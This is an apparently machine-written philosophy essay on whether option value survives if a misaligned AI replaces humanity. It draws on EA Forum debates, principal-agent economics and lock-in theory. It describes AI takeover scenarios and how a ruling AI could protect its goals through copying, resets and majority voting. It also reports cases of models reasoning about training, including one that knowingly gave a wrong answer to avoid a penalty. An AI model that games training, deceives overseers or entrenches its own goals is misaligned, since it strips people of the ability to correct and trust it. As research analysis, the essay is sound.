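# Option value when misaligned AI replaces humanity

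## The option value argument and the two meanings of extinction

Option value is the gain from being able to decide something later, with more knowledge. For example, a company that leases an oil field can wait to see where the price goes before it drills, and the right to wait is worth money even in a year when drilling would only break even. Philosophers who write about the long-term future have applied the idea to the survival of humanity. Nobody knows whether the centuries ahead will contain more good than bad. If people survive, they can keep studying the question, and if they conclude that the future will be bad, they can change course or even let their civilization end. Extinction would permanently remove these choices, so even a person who doubts that the future will be good has a reason to prevent extinction.

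This reasoning assumes that extinction leaves nobody behind to make decisions. The assumption fits asteroids and engineered viruses reasonably well, but it may not fit advanced AI, because AI systems that outlast humanity could go on building things, settling other planets and making plans. They could still learn more and change course. The value of that by human standards is hard to judge, partly because writers use the word "extinction" for two different events.

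### Keeping the choice open

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. We do not know whether the future, if humanity survives, will be good or bad on balance.
2. People who live later will know more than we do, about the world and about ethics.
3. If they conclude that the future will be bad, they can still stop.
4. The extinct cannot start again.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, sets out the argument in nearly this form before attacking it. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should see great option value in keeping their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. The philosopher William MacAskill supplied the third step in his 2014 thesis, writing that survivors can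 always let themselves go extinct later or, more realistically, greatly shrink their population. Stopping can also mean something milder, such as deciding not to settle space.

Suppose, for example, that the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and that an empty future is worth 0. Someone who has to decide permanently now can let civilization continue, with an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 100 = 0, or end it and get 0. If they can instead wait until they know which future it is, they can let civilization continue in the good case, for +100, and end it in the bad case, for 0. The expected value is then ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50, so waiting is worth 50 more than deciding now.

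With these payoffs, waiting can be worth at most 50. If the good future has probability *p*, the gain from waiting is 100 times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A person who is 90% sure of the good future expects 80 from going ahead now and 90 from waiting, a gain of only 10. So the argument is strongest for people who are torn about the future and weak for confident optimists, who have other reasons to prevent extinction. The example also assumes that waiting does no harm. If the bad future does 10 units of harm before anyone recognises it, the gain at even odds drops from 50 to 45.

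### The premise about who decides

In the example, the whole gain over simply letting civilization run comes from the bad branch, where someone has to notice what is happening and stop it. Rozendal (2019) examined this requirement in a philosophy master's thesis, *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*. An asset has high option value when its owner may or may not need it later, cannot get it back once it is lost, and can act on better information when it arrives. Human civilization more or less meets the first two conditions, but Rozendal thought the argument was weakest on the third.

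In an excerpt from the thesis, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, Rozendal divided this last condition into ability and motivation. Future people must be able to change the course of history, which includes being able to coordinate with one another, and they must want to change it if the future looks bad. If they learn that the future is worth −100 but cannot stop it, or do not care to, its value stays at −100. The expected value then falls back to 0, and waiting gains nothing.

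The example hides this because the same "someone" assigns the values of +100 and −100 and later makes the decision. That is harmless for the oil company, but it is a substantial assumption for humanity, since the people who would decide are not the people now weighing whether to preserve the choice. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* wrote that the argument works best when the options are the reader's own, and that even then a person can become selfish or lose their ideals. Humanity as a whole is a different agent, and the commenter expected it to often choose the exact opposite.

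So the argument needs a fifth premise, that whoever survives is someone we would want to make the decision. "Want" here should refer to our reflected preferences, meaning what we would want after learning more and thinking longer under good conditions. Otherwise any successor who outgrew our mistakes would count against the premise.

Bostrom's wording contains the premise, since he hoped for a future version of humanity with great powers and "a propensity to use them wisely". Rozendal objected that survival may well lead to those powers but doesn't guarantee that humanity will use them wisely. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) judged the option value of survival to be small because indifferent or malicious agents would probably control most bad futures.

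The premise is open to doubt but not far-fetched when the survivors are human. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, described a view on which human survival matters because of its effect on the quality of the values that will govern the future. Our present values are surely mistaken in some ways, but they may still be the best starting point. The alternatives are to leave the future to nature, which is indifferent, or to a successor species with its own values, and neither gave him much confidence. He offered this as one possible reason to care about survival and did not try to prove it. If it is right, the case for keeping the choice open is a case for keeping it open *for us*, and it does not automatically extend to anyone who might replace us.

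### Human extinction and total extinction

In March 2025 MacAskill proposed separate names for the two events that people call extinction. Human extinction means that no members of the human lineage remain. He drew the lineage widely, so that it takes in descendant species, post-humans (people whom technology has changed beyond recognition) and uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. Total extinction means that no intelligent life originating on Earth remains, AI included. Total extinction entails human extinction, but not the other way round. AI could take over and build a civilization of its own, or some other animal could evolve high intelligence after we have gone. (MacAskill's example was a civilization of gorillas.)

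The fourth step of the argument, that the extinct cannot start again, holds for humans in both cases. But after total extinction nobody is left to use new knowledge, while after human extinction there may be somebody. An AI civilization could discover that it was heading for a terrible outcome, and then either change course or carry on anyway.

Mogensen pointed out that how broadly we should define the human lineage depends on why its survival matters. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will exclude descendants whose minds and bodies have become too different from ours, but someone concerned with which values are in charge can accept very strange descendants, provided we could endorse the steps that led from us to them, especially the changes in values. MacAskill's wide definition includes uploads but excludes AI systems that people built and that did not begin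 as human minds.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for good development. It does not mention humans. If AI kills everyone and then builds a civilization, the extinction half of the definition does not apply, and the event is an existential catastrophe only if the AI's civilization falls drastically short of what was possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. A misaligned superintelligence might keep some humans alive in a future otherwise close to worthless, which would be an existential catastrophe without human extinction. The paper also notes that a person who cared only about the survival of human-originating civilization would have no reason to work on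 AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, because that civilization would continue even if AI killed every human.

### The dispute on the EA Forum

Members of the EA Forum ran into the same problem during their Existential Choices Debate Week, from 17 to 23 March 2025. They voted on whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures where "we" survive. In a footnote to the opening post, *Announcing*, the organisers defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the expected value of the future probably lies in worlds where digital minds matter morally and flourish. They later added a note on an odd case, in which conscious AI systems are living good lives but killed all the humans in the past. This is not extinction under their definition, which the organisers decided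 to treat as "a feature not a bug".

Some voters rejected the footnote's definition of extinction. One wrote in the *Discussion Thread* that they had ignored the footnote because it completely changed the meaning of the statement: AI could take over and wipe out biological humans this century without that counting as extinction. Another thought that much of the human extinction AI might cause would fall outside the definition, but expected people to count it as extinction anyway.

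Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, explained that a world with no humans and many non-conscious AI systems should count as extinction, and called it one of the key scenarios. In the *Discussion Thread*, the organiser suggested amending the definition to match, so that a world of morally valuable digital minds would count as survival and a world of intelligent but non-conscious AI would not. A voter objected that this builds a moral judgement into the definition, so people who do not believe in objective moral truths might never agree on whether an extinction had taken place. The voter also asked how to classify a world where one small component of the AI system had a little moral value, and suggested instead sorting the work by four kinds of activity that MacAskill had listed.

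The estimates people gave in Tremlett's symposium show how much the wording mattered. A participant writing as finm put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because the event wouldn't count as extinction if any AI survived. MacAskill tentatively gave a 1 to 5% chance of reaching a point of no return this century, which he described as humans and most other mammals dying and no technological species ever evolving again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on AI, said about 90% if there is no moratorium. He thought that AI successors would probably be neither "life" nor morally important, so a misaligned AI that destroyed the biosphere would leave nothing that counted. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but finm and Colbourn could agree on every event of the coming century and still disagree about whether extinction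 had occurred.

The original footnote is more useful for questions about option value, though not for the reason the organisers gave. An option holder is whoever can change a civilization's course at a given time. A moral patient is a being whose welfare or interests matter for their own sake. An AI might be one without being the other, because changing course requires knowledge, power and a goal, but doesn't obviously require consciousness. A civilization of machines that feel nothing could have no value in itself and still be able to create beings whose lives are worth a great deal, or to leave the rest of the universe alone. Calling that world "extinct" ignores the option holder without considering what it would do.

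### Three outcomes and three answers

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control of the future against human wishes, whether or not humans die. One commenter on *Announcing* guessed that only about a third of takeovers would kill basically all humans within a century. AI succession means AI agents carry on a civilization after humans are gone. A takeover can lead to succession. A handoff, in which humans deliberately pass major decisions to AI, can also lead to it if people later die out.

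A misaligned successor is an AI, or a civilization of AIs, that runs the future according to goals its makers did not intend. Those goals could still be good. They could also be harmful, or worthless, as in the stock example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

| Outcome | Who remains | Who could change course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human survival | Humans or their descendants, perhaps with AI | Humans, as long as they keep control |
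| AI succession | AI agents only | The AI agents, if anyone |
| Total extinction | No intelligent life from Earth | Nobody |

A takeover that spares some humans does not fit the table well. Humanity survives but no longer makes the decisions, so in terms of option value this case is closer to succession than to ordinary survival.

The middle row is the uncertain one. If a misaligned successor replaces the chooser in the example, and the futures are still worth +100 and −100 by our reflected preferences, it may *preserve* option value. In that case, it finds out which future it is in and continues the good one or stops the bad one, so the expected value is 50, the same as if we had decided ourselves.

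Or human extinction may *destroy* the option value. The successor might be unable to change course because of lock-in, a state in which a civilization's goals or institutions persist indefinitely and nobody inside can change them. It might also be free to change course but not care about the difference between our +100 and our −100. In both cases civilization continues and the expected value is 0. Long and careful thought by the successor would not necessarily help. Another comment on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* imagined paperclip maximizers that delay their project to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead. They are free to choose, but nothing we care about depends on what they choose.

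The remaining possibility is that the successor *inverts* option value. It understands its situation and is free to act, but it chooses what we would reject, continuing the future worth −100 and shutting down the one worth +100. The expected value is then −50. By our standards, the successor's freedom makes the outcome worse, since a civilization locked into continuing in either case would average 0.

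## What it is worth to leave the decision to another agent

Most real successors would probably only partly share our reflected preferences. They might agree with us about some futures and not others, or know far more than we do while wanting something slightly different. Delegated option value is the gain or loss, by our standards, from leaving a decision to a better-informed agent whose values may differ from ours. Its size depends on how far the agent's extra knowledge can make up for the difference in values.

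### What later agents would need

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz examined this question for one decision, whether to colonize space. They picked it because nearly all the beings who might ever exist would live in futures where civilization spreads beyond Earth, so staying on Earth is the main way for later agents to limit harm. Their term "future agents" covers not only humans but also a misaligned AI that humans have lost control of.

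Leaving the decision to these agents has option value only if they would decide better than we would, judged by our reflected preferences. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list three ways this could happen.

Later agents could have better values than we do. We find many of our ancestors' moral views repugnant, and they would think the same of ours. Each generation tends to regard its own values as obviously correct, so our confidence in ours is weak evidence that they are. Later agents could therefore make better decisions than we would even if their values only partly match what we would want after reflection, because our present values also match it only partly.

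They could also have better judgement. With more science, better forecasting and perhaps greater intelligence, they would have a clearer idea of what colonization would be like.

Finally, they could do better on Rozendal's two requirements, motivation and ability. They might have to turn down large economic gains, and they would need enough coordination to stop every party from launching ships.

An advance in values, judgement or coordination could produce a sounder view of whether to colonize. But to refrain from colonizing, the agents must pass a threshold in all three, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz think may be quite high. A civilization with excellent ethics but no means of restraining its members would still colonize, so a little progress may add no option value. An AI successor might do well on judgement and coordination and still fail on values.

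The value of deferring also depends on what we are uncertain about. If I don't know whether preventing suffering is much more important than creating happiness, I gain by leaving the decision to later agents, who may work that out. But if I am confident in my ethics and doubt only whether the agents in charge will be altruistic, I gain nothing by deferring to them. Much of the uncertainty about misaligned AI is of this second kind.

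### Where the gain comes from

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with made-up numbers. They assume a 50% chance that we would, after reflection, adopt a disvalue-focused view, on which preventing bad things matters far more than creating good ones. Otherwise we would adopt a balanced view. They also assume a 50% chance that good actors, who have exactly our reflected preferences, control the future. Otherwise indifferent actors control it, and their values are orthogonal to ours, neither favouring nor opposing what we care about. The table gives the value of space colonization in each case.

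| Our view after reflection | Indifferent actors, with or without the option to stop | Good actors without the option | Good actors with the option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disvalue-focused | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 | 100 |

If the two uncertainties are independent, each combination of view and actor has a probability of one in four. Without the option to stop, the expected value is (−100 − 10 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −3.75. With it, the expected value is (−100 + 0 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −1.25. The gain of 2.5 comes entirely from good actors who conclude that the disvalue-focused view is right and stop, which changes −10 to 0. Indifferent actors could also stop, but they have no reason to.

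The option can't prevent most of the harm in the table. If somebody with our reflected preferences could also stop the indifferent actors, the −100 and the −5 would both become 0 and the expected value would rise to 25. That is 28.75 more than letting everything run, and the good actors' option accounts for only about 9% of that gain. More generally, if the actors are good with probability *g*, the option adds 5*g*. It is worth 0.5 if good actors have a one in ten chance of being in charge, and nothing if a successor with orthogonal values is certain to be in charge.

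But −1.25 is still below 0. If stopping now would leave an empty universe worth 0, then on these invented numbers, leaving the decision open is better than a future that nobody can stop but worse than stopping now. These two comparisons are easy to confuse because they give the same answer when the expected value of continuing is 0, as in the +100 and −100 example.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Lukas Gloor, who made the same objection without numbers. If we leave moral philosophy to our descendants, he argued, they will act on a suffering-focused ethics "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when careful altruists are already in control. He thought most expected suffering comes from things going wrong unexpectedly and passing a point of no return. In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, Rozendal added that the option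 can be misused. If a small altruistic group had the power to end civilization because its future looked terrible, a small ambitious group could use the same power even if the future looked wonderful.

I think the objection is right about where the gain falls, but some gain remains. Gloor himself allowed that some risk of terrible outcomes would remain after long reflection, and that our descendants might learn things that change which risks look worst. He thought option value makes preventing extinction noticeably, but not overwhelmingly, more important. Brauner and Grosse-Holz called option value "fairly moderate". In their model, where the value of the future had a 90% interval from −0.9 to 0.9 in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07.

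### Why some options can have negative value

Nothing in the table gets worse when the actors gain an option, partly because of how Brauner and Grosse-Holz define option value. They count only the option not to colonize space, and only when agents use it for altruistic reasons. This value would be negative only if altruists declined to colonize mainly in the futures where we, after reflection, would have wanted them to go. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that very unlikely. Indifferent agents can't make the value negative, because they never decline for altruistic reasons.

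In a footnote they contrast this with option value in general, which covers any change of strategy later agents might make after learning more. General option value can be negative if those agents have bad values or understand the world worse than we do. Suppose an AI successor decides not to settle other planets because its project needs only the resources of the solar system. The decision has nothing to do with altruism, so it falls outside the narrow definition, but it could still prevent a wonderful future or a horrible one.

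Brauner and Grosse-Holz left out the general kind of option value to avoid counting it twice. A perfect estimate of how good the future will be would already include it, and they had already allowed for agents' ordinary ability to learn and adapt in other parts of their article. Their finding that option value is small therefore applies only to altruistic decisions not to colonize space. A misaligned successor would make all the other decisions too, so to judge AI succession we need the general kind, which can be negative.

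Whether the value is positive or negative also depends on whose preferences we judge it by. Leaving the decision to *humans* can have negative value for someone whose preferences on reflection oppose those of most of humanity, like the commenter who expected humanity to choose the opposite.

### A formula for partial agreement

A simple formula makes the general kind easier to reason about. It is an illustration and not a published result.

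Let *v* be the value to us of letting civilization continue, where stopping is worth 0. We don't know *v*, so we give it a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The successor has its own valuation *w*, also normal with mean 0, and it continues only if *w* is positive. The two valuations are jointly normal with correlation ρ. When ρ is 1, the successor ranks futures exactly as we would. When ρ is 0, its ranking is unrelated to ours, and when ρ is −1, its ranking is the reverse of ours.

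The calculation goes as follows:

1. Let *z* be the successor's valuation in units of its own standard deviation. Among all the futures with a given *z*, the average value to us is ρσ*z*.
2. The successor continues when *z* is positive. When *z* is negative it stops, and we get 0.
3. The average of *z*, with every negative value replaced by 0, is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.
4. So the expected value of leaving the decision to the successor is ρσ/√(2π), or about 0.4ρσ.

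If we had to decide now, we would expect 0 whether we continued or stopped, so the whole of 0.4ρσ is delegated option value. It has the same sign as ρ. With σ = 100, a successor in perfect agreement with us is worth 40, one with ρ = 0.5 is worth 20, one with orthogonal values is worth 0, and one with ρ = −0.5 costs us 20. (Perfect agreement was worth 50 in the earlier example because every future there was worth exactly +100 or −100. A bell curve has many futures near 0, where the choice hardly matters.)

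The correlation depends on both the successor's values and its knowledge. In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe people who care only about some good X, while later agents care equally about X, Y and Z. They suggest that the later agents might still produce more X than we would, since they know so much more. The formula supports this. If the three goods vary independently and by the same amount, and the later agents know everything relevant, then ρ = 1/√3, or about 0.58, and the delegation is worth 23 when σ = 100. If we have the right values but our forecasts correlate at only 0.3 with the truth, deciding for ourselves is worth 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12, so we do better to hand the decision to the later agents, even though they mostly care about other things.

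But this works only because they care about X to some degree. If the successor's values are orthogonal, ρ stays at 0 no matter how much it learns.

The formula also gives a rough interpretation of the 0.07 estimate. If the value of the future is normally distributed and centred on 0, a 90% interval from −0.9 to 0.9 implies a σ of about 0.55. Perfect agreement would then be worth about 0.22, and 0.07 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.3. The comparison is loose because Brauner and Grosse-Holz were modelling their narrower kind of option value.

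So far we have had no idea whether continuing is good or bad on average. Suppose instead that *v* has mean μ, and that the successor decides by a fair coin toss, independent of *v*. Handing over the decision is then worth μ/2 on average. If we decided now, we would continue if μ was positive, which is worth μ on average, and stop if it was negative, which is worth 0. Either way, we lose |μ|/2 on average by handing over. If μ is 20 or −20, for example, the loss is 10.

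A successor that is equally likely to continue or stop, but whose valuation correlates with ours, has a delegated option value of

ρσ/√(2π) − |μ|/2.

Leaving the decision to another agent has positive value only if the correlation ρ is greater than about 1.25|μ|/σ. If σ = 100, the correlation has to exceed 0.25 when μ = 20 and 0.75 when μ = 60. The more sure we are of the right answer, the higher the correlation must be before we should want a successor to decide.

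Actual successors probably won't stop half the time. If a successor always carries on, whatever it learns, an optimist loses nothing, because the optimist would have continued anyway, but a pessimist loses the full |μ|. In an intermediate case, μ is still 0 and the successor leans so strongly towards continuing that it would stop in only about 2% of futures. The factor of 0.4 then falls to about 0.05. Even a perfect correlation is worth only 5 when σ = 100, because the successor almost never acts on the things we agree about.

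We also don't know ρ. All else equal, we only need its expected value, because the formula is linear in ρ. Even odds of 0.6 and 0 are worth the same as a certain 0.3. But the formula uses the same correlation for every future, and Gloor objects that agreement is lowest in the futures that are going worst. If he is right, a correlation based on how well successors would choose in pleasant futures will overstate the value of their choice.

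### When economists would delegate

Economists have studied a very similar problem inside firms. A principal, such as a chief executive, has authority over a decision, and an agent, such as a division manager, knows more about it but wants something different. *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (Semenov, 2012) describes Bengt Holmström's 1977 results that the principal should give the agent more freedom when the agent is better informed and when the agent's preferences are closer to the principal's. Both changes raise ρ in the formula.

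*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating a decision to an agent with asking the agent for advice. The principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. A biased agent shades its advice and the principal discounts it, so information is lost. When the conflict is small, this loss distorts the outcome much more than the agent's bias would if the agent made the decision, as *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) explains.

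After extinction, a successor would have nobody to advise, so humanity, the principal, can only leave the decision to the successor or settle it beforehand, without the information the successor would have. Deciding early can't be better for the principal than hearing advice, because the principal is free to ignore advice. So wherever delegation is better than advice, it is also better than deciding early.

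Dessein's setting has a continuous range of actions, like the size of a budget. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied a yes-or-no decision, which is closer to the choice between continuing and stopping. The project is either good or bad. The agent sees a signal of the project's quality and gets a bonus on top of the principal's payoff if a good project goes ahead. The bonus makes the agent accept on weaker evidence than the principal would.

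To see how much bias the principal can tolerate, suppose a good project is worth 100, a bad one loses 100, and the chance of a good one is 40%. Deciding alone, the principal rejects the project and gets 0. With the simple signal that Garfagnini and colleagues use for their examples, an agent with no bias would bring the principal 16 on average. An agent with a bonus of 100, who values good projects twice as highly as the principal does, would still bring in 13. At a bonus of 500, delegating is worth no more than rejecting everything, and above that the principal should decide alone.

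The model assumes that the agent loses exactly as much as the principal when a bad project goes ahead, and any encouragement this result offers about imperfect successors depends on that assumption. The agent is overeager, but it dislikes failure for the same reasons the principal does. An AI that wanted only paperclips would lose nothing when a future turned out badly for us, so its extra knowledge would not help us in the same way.

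Garfagnini and colleagues also studied a principal who has private evidence. If she can delegate the decision after seeing that evidence, she does so only when it is middling, and decides for herself when it is very favorable or very unfavorable. The |μ|/2 penalty follows the same pattern. But in their model she does even better by keeping the authority and hearing a recommendation, which requires her to be alive.

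As another safeguard, firms can limit a biased agent to a set of permitted decisions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses how a principal should set those limits. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof give a small example in which a manager and a worker choose among three projects, and only the worker knows the circumstances. Usually they want the same project. When they don't, the manager likes A best, the worker likes C best, and B is a compromise. If their interests agree 60% of the time, the manager expects 60 points from giving the worker a free choice, 64 from always picking A, and 70 from letting the worker choose but banning C. A free choice is best for the manager only when their interests agree more than 70% of the time, and always picking A is best when they agree less than about 52% of the time.

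When Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this in a laboratory experiment, managers who delegated did impose tighter limits as their interests diverged from the worker's. But managers often preferred to keep their authority and ask the worker for information instead of delegating.

Dessein found that a principal who keeps a right of veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. But *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* describes a model in which keeping a veto is better at any feasible level of conflict, provided that poor projects are common enough and the threat of a veto makes the agent drop poor projects it would otherwise have carried out.

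An AI takeover could easily involve the kind of extreme conflict in which both analyses favour a veto, but if humans were extinct, they could not veto the AI's decisions, limit it to a list of permitted ones, or dismiss it if it turned out badly. In a handoff, people could at least ask beforehand whether the AI's values were close enough to theirs to justify giving it the decision, but in a takeover they would not get to choose. Once humans were gone, any limits on the successor would have to come from the way it was built or from other AI agents.

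## Who could still change course after a takeover

Changing course takes power, knowledge and a motive. After an AI takeover, a single ruling AI might have all three, or one or more of many competing AIs might. Even a human might have them, if some people survive the takeover or the AIs later bring humans back.

### Why a ruling AI would protect its goals

A single AI in charge of everything would have more power to change course than any government in history, and would probably know more, but it might lack a reason to change.

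An agent that pursues a goal judges every option by that goal, including the option of changing it. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and could rewrite itself, without losing any skill, to want staples instead. It judges the rewrite by how many paperclips would result, and an AI that wanted staples would make hardly any. So it doesn't make the change, and it has the same reason to stop anyone else from making it. This holds even if the AI has no fear of death or attachment to its own identity.

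More knowledge wouldn't change the result. The AI might learn enough physics to replace all its plans for making paperclips. It might also learn exactly what humans would have wanted after reflection, but it would treat this as another fact about the world, useful mainly for predicting humans.

Some goals leave room for revision. An AI might want whatever it would endorse after long thought. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a study of how AI could make goals permanent, mentions in a footnote that some values explicitly count lock-in as bad. An AI might also have no single, clear goal. Human values seem to consist of many heuristics and intuitions that shift with experience, and an AI's could be similar.

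Even a mind with messy goals may become stable once it can edit itself. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher, and also chooses to want to keep that desire. Such a preference is likely to last because the person who holds it doesn't want to change it.

Current models occasionally reason about protecting their values. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes tests at the safety lab Apollo Research in which the model GLM-5.3 considered, unprompted, how its actions in training might shape later models. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training episode in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 knew that a published answer was wrong but reasoned that training would penalise it for answering honestly.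 These episodes are very weak evidence about a successor to humanity. GLM-5.3 seemed to think its goals were the ones its developers intended, and reasoning about a training update is far from being able to hold goals fixed for a million years.

### How copying could hold goals fixed

Human rulers have often wanted to make their values permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would remove the main causes of such failures. A digital ruler does not age, and guards that share its goals have no reason to change sides. If it rules the whole world, no foreign army can invade. Once its civilization has invented every major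 technology, there are no major inventions left to upset the balance of power.

A digital mind can also leave behind an exact copy of itself. Long after a takeover, an AI could start up a copy made on the first day and ask it to judge a situation that nobody had foreseen. Writing preserves only a fragment of what the writer thought, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about later technologies.

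A civilization can repair errors caused by failing hardware if it keeps several copies of its data and corrects any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year, and a machine makes these corrections once a year. With three copies, a bit is lost only if at least two go wrong in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. With 21 copies, a mind of ten trillion bits could last a billion years with only about a 4 in a million chance of losing a single bit.

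These figures are illustrative, but they show why storage is the easier part of the problem. The resources needed grow in proportion to the number of copies, while the risk of losing them all falls exponentially, and modern error-correcting codes are much more efficient than simple repetition. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but an earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the copies have to be far apart, eventually on different planets. After that, only a civilization-wide disaster or a deliberate attack could erase the original goals.

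Changes from learning are harder to prevent than damage to data, which error correction can guard against. An AI that runs a civilization has to take in new facts and adjust its habits of thought. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, experience might shift them even when it processes its data correctly.

A goal becomes hard to apply when the concepts that define it change their meaning. For example, if training left an AI wanting its users' approval, it would have to work out what counts as a user once humans were extinct, and two copies of it might reach different answers.

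Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways for an institution run by AI to limit this kind of drift:

- It can start fresh copies of the original mind to judge important cases, brief them in different ways, and let them argue.
- It can frequently reset its working AIs to a state that has passed thorough tests.
- AIs that have learned little since their last reset can supervise those that have learned more.
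- Many slightly different AIs can answer the same question independently and take a majority vote.
- If some argument or discovery keeps causing trouble, the institution can avoid it. In the extreme it can halt philosophy, or all technological progress.

As they acknowledge, such measures would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as those that come from corruption. This matters for option value because the argument relies on later agents learning something that changes their minds. In a civilization that used all these safeguards, an AI that had learned something that important would look like one that had drifted, and its less-informed supervisors might reset it. The civilization could still change course, but it would keep discarding the knowledge that could give it a reason to do so.

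Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about storage and about defence against outside disruption as solid. They are less sure that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they think it more likely than not. They are most confident that a civilization could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely.

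But they had in mind institutions that people would set up deliberately, after learning how to give AI systems the goals they choose. They explicitly don't address whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Any digital mind could be copied, backed up and reset, but it might not have a solution to alignment. An AI that came to power because its makers couldn't control its goals might know no better than they did how to control the goals of a more capable successor. It could rely on copies of itself to be safe, and human-level AI seems to be enough for lock-in. So for a while a misaligned ruler might have to choose between becoming more intelligent and being sure that its goals would stay the same.

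### Unable to change, or unwilling

The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in by what has become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it is often hard to say what an agent could do, especially when its makers designed it to dislike certain changes. They instead consider a feature of the future locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has shrunk significantly. In the simplest case, which *What is lock in* attributes to Riedel, one AGI is the highest authority in the world and its values do not change over time.

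MacAskill also thinks that a definition based on impossibility leaves out some central cases. A society's rulers might be able to reconsider their views and reshape the society, but never do so. For option value, this is usually no better than being unable to change.

A society may also be stable because it has already used its option to change course. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's best guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind. The thoughtful society has lost nothing by settling. A misaligned successor might also settle only after long reflection. We could then infer little from its stability about how much option value had been wasted unless we knew what it had reflected on.

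Lock-in can build up gradually. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can expect to hold power for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. If the leaders faced a constant 10% risk of losing control in each period, they would almost certainly lose it eventually. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of staying in control forever, and more than half of the total risk falls in the first period. So if a ruling AI is ever dislodged, it will probably happen early.

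Even a civilization that can still change course may lose that ability over time. If it has a 1% chance per century of entering a state it can never leave, it has a 63% chance of entering one within 10,000 years.

On the EA Forum, Vasco Grilo questioned the AI researcher Paul Christiano's claim that aligned AI keeps all our options open, and asked why an unaligned AI would have less option value. The reply was that some actions lock in the future irreversibly, and that an AI with randomly drawn values could be expected to take such actions aggressively.

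The second reason is a forecast, and the argument depends mostly on it. *AGI and Lock-in* supports the forecast only partly, because it mainly argues that lock-in would be feasible and says much less about how likely anyone is to attempt it. The methods it describes would also work for a human dictator with obedient AI. A full answer to Grilo would have to show that aligned AI is less likely to lead to lock-in. The obvious difference is that an aligned AI may take instructions from people, who sometimes change their minds, while the paperclip AI follows only its own goal, which gives it no reason to reconsider.

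### Many competing AIs

The AIs that take over may have no single ruler. Systems from several developers could share power or fight over it, and copies of one system could diverge as they learned different things. Their goals could then keep changing for a long time without any agent choosing how.

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* warned that AGI could make one set of values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the book had mixed up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, decentralized competition in a stable environment gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common.

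Hanson thought immortality was far from enough for the takeover version. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but it changes and decays. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Hanson doubted that AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning could not change. He also doubted that one AI would improve itself so fast that it outgrew everyone else, and he saw no other scenario in the book that could give a single power such complete control.

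Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. A firm's values change partly because its founders leave and new people bring different ideas, but an institution staffed by AIs could keep its founders or restart them from storage. Software often decays because the systems around it change while its code stays the same. An old program may stop working, but it rarely starts serving a new purpose unless somebody edits it.

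The doubt about a separate module is stronger. Finnveden and colleagues concede that an AI's values might be spread throughout its thinking, as human values seem to be, so they rely on resets and supervision, which only work if some authority enforces them. Their most ambitious claim assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. A takeover by many AIs with different goals would not automatically produce such an agreement.

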